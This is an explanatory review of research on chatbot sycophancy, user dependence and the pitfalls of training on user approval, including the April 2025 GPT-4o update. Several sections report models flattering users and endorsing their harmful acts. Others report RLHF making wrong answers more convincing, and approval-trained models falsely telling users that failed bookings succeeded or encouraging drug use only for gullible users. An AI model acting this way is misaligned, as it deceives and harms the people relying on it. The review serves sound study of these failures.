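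People responding to general requests for advice endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The models also endorsed the user's actions in 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time on general advice, more than twice the human rate. However, the rates for general advice and harmful acts exclude answers that took no explicit side, which were the majority. The typical model took a side on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

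### Advice about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in the role of the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions or to disapprove of them.

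Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who received endorsement.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
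| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also preferred the endorsing chatbot. In the live chats, they rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher, trusted it more by a similar amount, and rated their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not detectably reduce the reply's influence on their judgment.

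It is less clear that the endorsed users were worse informed. The imagined disputes at least had a crowd's verdict for comparison, and endorsement moved people away from it. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right. Some of the 800 participants probably owed no apology, and a chatbot that talked them into one would not have helped them. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's judgment of a conflict, but not which group ended up closer to the truth.

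### Students who did not notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, chose a task where they knew the answers. They gave 24 undergraduates two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors that made its predictions worse. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a different chatbot for each. For both chatbots, another model with access to the solutions identified any misconception in the student's message. One chatbot then tended to correct the misconception, while the other had instructions to agree with it.

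Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. This gap is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the agreeing chatbot to go along with mistakes.

The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference, and another 5 mentioned only differences in things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation. One student thought the work had gone worse with the agreeing chatbot because their own questions were uninformed. Another gave the correcting chatbot a low mark for reliability because it had contradicted the student's mistaken belief.

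The students did notice some difference, giving the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and for how much the program had improved. With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in the other ratings. Still, anyone relying on the ratings for helpfulness and reliability would have missed a nearly tenfold difference in results.

### Feeling understood and understanding more

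People can like a chatbot because it seems to understand them, whether or not they learn anything from it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an affirming chatbot or a neutral one. People rated the affirming chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but rated the two about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

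In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% wanted to continue with the affirming one. These people were more likely than those who preferred another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. So people can sometimes distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice if researchers ask about each separately, whereas an overall rating combines the two.

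A more accurate assistant may even get lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions on how to behave. In automated tests where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most flattering version. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. They may have been reacting to its manner, since the policy questions had no right answers. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

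Users' feeling that they understand a subject is also unreliable. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. A chatbot could mislead them without saying anything false. If the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "numbers that rise by two", the chatbot could offer 6, 8, 10 as a further example. The example is correct because it fits both rules, but it gives the user more apparent support for the wrong guess. On average, people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became slightly more confident over three rounds. Checking each example would reveal no error, because the problem is the chatbot's choice of examples.

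### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, with an automatic test instead of a second model scoring the programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

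After the training, the share of answers the judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although hardly any more answers were correct. Judges accepted 65% of wrong answers about the texts in one experiment, up from 41%, and 70% in another, up from 47%. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests the judges tended to try.

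Later work gives reason to doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model had received only the beginning of each text during training. In more than 85% of cases, this was too little to answer the question. The scoring model had received none of the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared.

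Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human judges. The gaming also disappeared when they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, so the missing text is probably not the whole explanation. Part of the original finding remains, namely that a training process with poor information produced wrong answers that careful, paid judges found more convincing. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that chatbots trained on users' feedback can go wrong in this way, and a later section describes a GPT-4o update that did.

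### People who never used the chatbot

Cheng and colleagues also analysed the letters that participants wrote to the other party in the conflict. Of those who had been criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed. If people behave the same way outside the experiment, one in four recipients would miss an apology or admission of fault because the sender had consulted the more agreeable adviser, which the sender would also rate more highly.

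The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that developers optimise for the current user's satisfaction, which leaves effects on anyone else mostly invisible. Following users for longer wouldn't solve this, because a user who loses a friend over a quarrel may remain sure for years that the friend was to blame.

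To measure such effects, researchers would have to ask the other person. They could recruit both parties to a real dispute, randomly choose which chatbot one of them talks to, and ask the other a few weeks later how things stood between them. Both would have to agree to take part, which would exclude the most bitter disputes. Counting apologies would not be enough, because a chatbot could increase them by persuading users to accept blame for things that weren't their fault.

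### Harmful compared with what?

Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) objects that experiments like these do not show whether using a chatbot harms people. The critical chatbot of Cheng and colleagues was not neutral, since in one experiment it was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The humans they compared with chatbots were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship with the user to protect. Someone without a chatbot would more likely talk to a partner or friend, or brood alone, and a friend might be just as quick to take their side. Tappin argues that the harm depends on which of these the chatbot replaces.

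He is right that the experiments leave the size of the harm unknown. The 1.04-point gap in certainty between people who used an endorsing chatbot and people who used a condemning one could mean that the endorsing chatbot raised certainty by a point, that the condemning one lowered it by a point, or something in between. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as endorsement.

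Experiments with other comparisons have found less harm. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in a further study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found an AI adviser more sycophantic than a human one, but they were about equally confident in their decisions whether the AI, a human or nobody had advised them.

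The strongest support for Tappin comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared chatbot users with people who had no chat. The study gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

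The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that did not. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with it than if they did not. On questions with correct answers, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned from the chatbot's arguments and, on average, allowed for its bias. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

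Most of these decisions were small or hypothetical, and few people would feel their pride was at stake in dividing three dollars. A chatbot could plausibly help with such choices and still make a family quarrel worse. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that a sycophantic chatbot generally leaves people worse off than having no chatbot.

The objection offers much less support for user ratings as a measure of quality. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know which one serves users better, so the right comparison is between the two versions. Bo and colleagues made this comparison, and their students' ratings of helpfulness gave almost no indication of which version served them better. Ratings don't always favour flattery, however. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, users found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

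### Testing what users know

Bo and colleagues also tested the students' knowledge directly. Before and after each chat, students judged 12 statements about the program, half of them true, by moving a slider from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign for false statements, so that a positive number meant a correct belief, and then averaged the scores. The correcting chatbot raised this average, mainly by weakening wrong beliefs, and the agreeing chatbot did not. The number of statements for which students put the slider on the correct side of zero hardly differed between the chatbots, so a quiz that ignored confidence would have shown little difference.

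This way of scoring has a flaw, because it rewards overconfidence. Someone who is 70% sure that a statement is true can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 points by moving the slider all the way to 100, and fewer points for any more modest answer. A chatbot that simply made people surer of everything would raise the average score of any group that was right more often than wrong. A squared penalty, known as the Brier score, avoids this. If someone gives a statement the probability $p$, and $x$ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the penalty is

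$$(p - x)^2$$

Someone who is 70% sure and answers 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Answering 100% raises it to 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, so exaggerating no longer helps.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. The agreeing chatbot scored 82% on a college-level computer science test and the correcting one 80%, and they answered open questions about equally well. They differed greatly only when a student had expressed a mistaken belief. A quiz about users' knowledge should therefore include facts that users tend to get wrong, especially where they would like the mistake to be true, and users should be able to tell the chatbot what they think before it answers.

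Tappin's question applies to knowledge too. He describes experiments on topics such as crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who did no research, but did no better than those who searched the web. These experiments mostly used older models, so the result may be different today.

A good quiz result is evidence about the rest of the advice only if the chatbot is as candid about things nobody can check. It may not be, especially if developers have trained it on questions with answer keys. For example, it might correct the arithmetic of the nurse from the opening section but still agree too readily that her manager is treating her unfairly.

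Some facts of this kind are unavailable to the nurse and the chatbot, but someone else knows them. The manager, for example, knows why he gave the nurse so many night shifts. Researchers who recruited both the manager and the nurse could ask him for his reasons and test whether her guesses about them became more accurate after the chat. He might not be candid, and even a full account of his reasons would not settle whether she should put up with the shifts.

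## Dependence measured over weeks and months

A quiz can show within an hour whether a chatbot left someone better informed, but dependence takes weeks or months to develop and is hard to recognise even then. If the nurse from the opening section consults a chatbot every evening for three months, she may be getting useful advice, she may be going through a difficult time, or she may have lost the confidence to decide anything alone. Only the last of these is dependence, but her usage log would look the same in all three cases.

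### Ways to measure dependence

Time spent is the easiest measure because developers already record it. But it doesn't distinguish between the nurse's three cases, and it misses people who open a chatbot only once a week but no longer make important decisions without it.

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, and more than half were of college or university students. Many of the questionnaires came from research on other habits, such as social media or smartphone use, and one study included seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Another used statements such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Someone who can't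 stop using ChatGPT, someone who feels close to it and someone who finds it better than a search engine could all get the same total score.

Dagnino and colleagues separate compulsive use from emotional dependence and from handing over one's thinking to an AI. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a newer questionnaire, developed with 1,259 people, that at least distinguishes emotional closeness to an AI from using it in place of human contact.

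Researchers can also record how upset people are when their access ends. However, people also miss things that were good for them, and a student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT may feel no distress until the exam.

Testing how people perform without the tool matches the definition of dependence most closely. Dagnino and colleagues report converging evidence that people who rely heavily on AI have weaker skills and do worse when it is unavailable. But most of the studies questioned people only once, so students who were already weaker may have relied on AI more. The test also works best when someone can score the performance. Nobody can score the nurse's next decision, but researchers could record whether she makes one, how long she takes and whom she asks.

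### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In 2025 the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, had nearly 1,000 adults use ChatGPT over four weeks. Their joint report, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also assigned the kind of conversation, such as personal or non-personal. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

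The engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. The kind of conversation mattered more. At moderate levels of use, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence and less problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. Which kind of conversation a developer preferred would therefore have depended on whether it measured only loneliness or only dependence.

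People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of daily use and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The worse outcomes among people who saw the chatbot as a friend or who tended to become attached in relationships are also only correlations. Voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for long periods every day, but the researchers randomly assigned only who got the voice, not how long they used it. Like the UK advice trial, this one had no group without a chatbot.

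In a parallel study, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional engagement was rare. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations much of the time. If dependence is concentrated in a similarly small group, it could easily be hidden in the trial's averages.

### Wanting a chatbot and benefiting from it

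Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with freely available weights, that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding this direction while the model runs makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it more formal and distant. They made five versions of the model by multiplying the direction by different amounts, or doses, from −1 to +1. They preferred this method to written instructions because a user can get a model to abandon an instruction.

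The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy debates, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions (positive doses) with the cool ones (negative doses). Every scale except the one for emotional health runs from 0 to 100.

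| Outcome | Warm minus cool | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no reliable difference | Little change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for the warm ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for the warm ones |
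| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but here people found the warm chatbots less engaging as the weeks went by, while becoming sadder about conversations ending and more interested in AI companionship.

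They gained no measurable health benefit. The margin of error for emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any benefit of warmth was probably small. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, and their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse afterward. This is consistent with the earlier trial from the same government institute, in which personal advice improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did.

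The evidence on wanting is less solid than the evidence on health. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to be a little sorry when something ends. To avoid relying on self-reports, the researchers also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. But goodbye rates did not differ reliably between the warm and cool versions, so some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

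Kirk and colleagues also classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure proves little by itself, because the classification has four groups, based on whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and about a quarter of participants would have landed in this one if their ratings had drifted at random. Comparing randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cool one, one additional person showed the dependency pattern, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When a warm version with personal conversations was compared with a cool version with policy debates, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

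Most of these effects peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers measured the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28.

Developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, which is when the warm versions had their largest lead. OpenAI has said that users coming back is one sign of success, but users may come back without benefiting. After a single chat, Cheng and colleagues' participants were more eager to return to a chatbot that had endorsed them. In this trial, people's desire for AI companionship grew, but their health did not improve.

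### Character.AI users a year later

Four weeks may be too short to see a habit change someone's life. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so, and also used them more for companionship and confided in them more. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

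These links are small. In standardised units, where 1 would be a perfect relation, the link between intensity of use and time with other people was −0.17, and the link between time with other people and well-being was about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the part of the relation between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being by this route.

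Zhang and colleagues say their results are consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the same results could come from people who started seeing less of their friends and then turned to a chatbot. How intensely people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and later use.

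The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because almost 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Roughly nine in ten of those still active answered the second survey. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being, so the losses could have biased the results as well as making them less precise.

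Losses like these can create a link where none exists. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 heavy users and 500 light users, and half of each group is doing well a year later, so use and well-being are unrelated. Only 20% of the heavy users who are doing well answer the second survey, perhaps because new jobs keep them busy, compared with 44% of everyone else. The survey then includes 50 heavy users who are doing well and 110 who aren't, along with 110 light users who are doing well and 110 who aren't. Among those who answer, 31% of heavy users are doing well, compared with 50% of light users. The overall response rate is 38%, about the same as in the Character.AI study.

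Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by using people's first answers and their track record on Prolific to estimate how likely each person was to return, then adjusting their models accordingly. This helps with differences measured at the start, but not with events during the year that affected both a person's life and whether they answered, like the new jobs in the example. With an effect as small as 0.02, even a mild bias of this kind could account for the whole result. It could also hide a larger effect if the people whom the chatbots harmed most were more likely to drop out.

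### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia for a year. They surveyed people four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The repeated surveys make it easier to see whether loneliness or the use of AI for companionship changed first.

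Folk and Dunn found a link in each direction, but with different measures. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The idea of a vicious circle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier, therefore depends on combining results from two different measures. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. According to PsyPost, their proposed explanation is that easy but shallow conversations with chatbots may crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

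Random assignment can separate the two directions, but the experiments so far don't agree. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no simple overall effect of chatbot use on loneliness, relationships or social health compared with a control group. In a much larger experiment with 12,365 French adults, half held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days and the rest went about their normal lives. Fortune (2026) reports that the chatbot users thought their conversations had gone better than they would have with a human, but that the chats may have left them lonelier.

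*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness over time, while chatting with a supportive chatbot did not. A chatbot that does no direct harm could therefore still leave people lonelier than they would otherwise be, if it takes up time they would have spent talking to other people.

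### When reliance is reasonable

Some psychologists think that researchers have been too quick to see a disorder. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on an *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but found that the studies don't demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, also question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. There is some support for their doubts, since most of the borrowed questionnaires are based on the assumption that heavy AI use works like gambling or gaming, which, as Dagnino and colleagues point out, researchers still need to test.

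The lack of proof of addiction in 12 studies is a good reason not to diagnose heavy users with one. It is a weaker reason to dismiss concerns about dependence, because some users may still be addicted and people can be dependent without being addicted. For example, a nurse may sleep well, see her friends and never feel a craving, yet have lost the ability to choose between two jobs without a chatbot.

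Reliance can also be sensible. People rely on maps, accountants and doctors, and few of them would gain much by learning to do without. Whether relying on a chatbot is a problem depends on what the person gives up and how often they will have to manage alone. Letting it settle every quarrel with a partner is more of a problem than letting it fill in a tax return, because the person loses practice at something they need all the time and can't hand over completely, rather than a skill they need once a year. A dependence score that treated the two cases alike would penalise chatbots for being useful, and a developer could improve the score by making the chatbot worse.

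### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change or remove an AI companion that people have grown used to, which lets researchers observe how users respond. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT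 also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

These are percentages of posts, and upset users probably post more than contented ones, so the share of users who were upset may have been much smaller. De Freitas also notes that people who post on these forums aren't typical, and may have fewer friends offline.

The posts show that some users cared a great deal about their chatbots, but not that the chatbots had been bad for them. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger over Replika to withdrawal, though it acknowledges that this may not be a clinical condition. But people also grieve for friends who were good for them. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, though it leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

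How people fare later would reveal more than how upset they are in the first month. The editorial on irreplaceable AI suggests worrying when someone repeatedly fails to adapt and their daily life suffers. To test for this, researchers could randomly give some people a chatbot for six months and others none, then withdraw it from half of the users and compare how all three groups handle decisions and quarrels over the next month. If the people who lost the chatbot were sad for a week but coped as well as those who kept it, they missed it without depending on it. If they coped worse than those who kept it but as well as those who never had it, the chatbot had been helping them. If they coped worse than those who never had it, even after some time to adjust, the chatbot had probably weakened their ability to cope.

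## User approval as a measure: the GPT-4o update and 1.5 million Claude conversations

Taking a chatbot away from half its users to see how they cope would take months. Companies can find out much sooner whether people like a new version, because ChatGPT and Claude both let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These are immediate ratings, which users give before they know the consequences of the advice. In April 2025 OpenAI used such ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then released it because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

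### The April 2025 update

The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

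An added signal can do this even if the main one is unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal was to blame.

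Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests that could have delayed it measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The employees who try out each new model by talking to it were less comfortable. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

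OpenAI chose to follow the favourable numbers despite the unease of a few experienced testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test could show that the new version increased users' approval, but approval was a poor measure of whether they were well advised.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend, so users may have helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it.

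OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later it promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was "risky". OpenAI defends the signal as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable for a program that crashes or a recipe without quantities, but less convincing for personal advice, where a thumbs-down may only mean that the user heard something unwelcome.

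GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI restored the earlier version. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

### What OpenAI has measured since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows they find ChatGPT useful.

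These two measures can conflict. If the nurse from the opening section settles her decision in one conversation and doesn't come back, she has done what she came for, but she lowers the return rate. OpenAI acknowledges in the same statement that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

Whether users did what they came for is the better of the two measures, but it doesn't account for whether their purpose was a good one. A user who came to hear that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault meets the standard if ChatGPT says so. OpenAI evidently doesn't mean the standard to apply so literally, because it also said that ChatGPT should help a user think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. OpenAI did not explain how it would find out whether users had done what they came for.

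OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment before its work with MIT. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring. After an update to GPT-5, replies in such conversations fell short of OpenAI's guidelines about 80% less often, and the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

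The 80% refers to ChatGPT's replies, not its users. A typical reply that meets the guidelines tells someone who prefers AI to people that they deserve human company too. Nobody has shown that users who read this see their friends more. The guidelines are also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

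Later tests work the same way, by checking the content of the model's replies. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released in August 2026, OpenAI had simulated users hold long conversations designed to draw out bad replies. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of the new main model's replies complied with policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two comparable and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores than before for emotional reliance in tests of how the model treats users under 18. Content checks are quick to repeat for every new model, unlike a four-week trial, and OpenAI would probably have caught the problem with the April 2025 update if it had had one for sycophancy.

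### Training that singles out a few users

The April update flattered almost everybody, which helps explain why it lasted only a weekend. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on approval can produce a model that gives harmful advice only to the users who reward it, which is harder to notice.

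The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to users played by other models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to respond more like it had in the approved conversations and less like it had in the others, and repeated the process with the new version. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. If every user approved of encouragement, the model began to encourage them within a few rounds.

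In another setting, the model had to book trips for users with software that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and they couldn't see what the software had done. The trained model often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of travelling. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the trained model steered people away from booking instead. Such steering is harder to recognise as deception, because a friend might also ask whether someone wants to go to New York in bad weather.

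Because not all real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues made most of the therapist's users "non-gameable", meaning that they approved of sound advice. Only a minority were "gameable", so harmful advice could win their approval. The model received a short description of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

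The average approval that training pushes up is, in this case,

$$0.98 \times A + 0.02 \times B$$

where $A$ is the approval of the 98% and $B$ that of the 2%. A model that treats everyone alike has to give up a lot of $A$ to gain a little $B$, so it does best by giving sound advice. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise $B$ and leave $A$ where it is. The gain is small, but nothing in the score counts against it.

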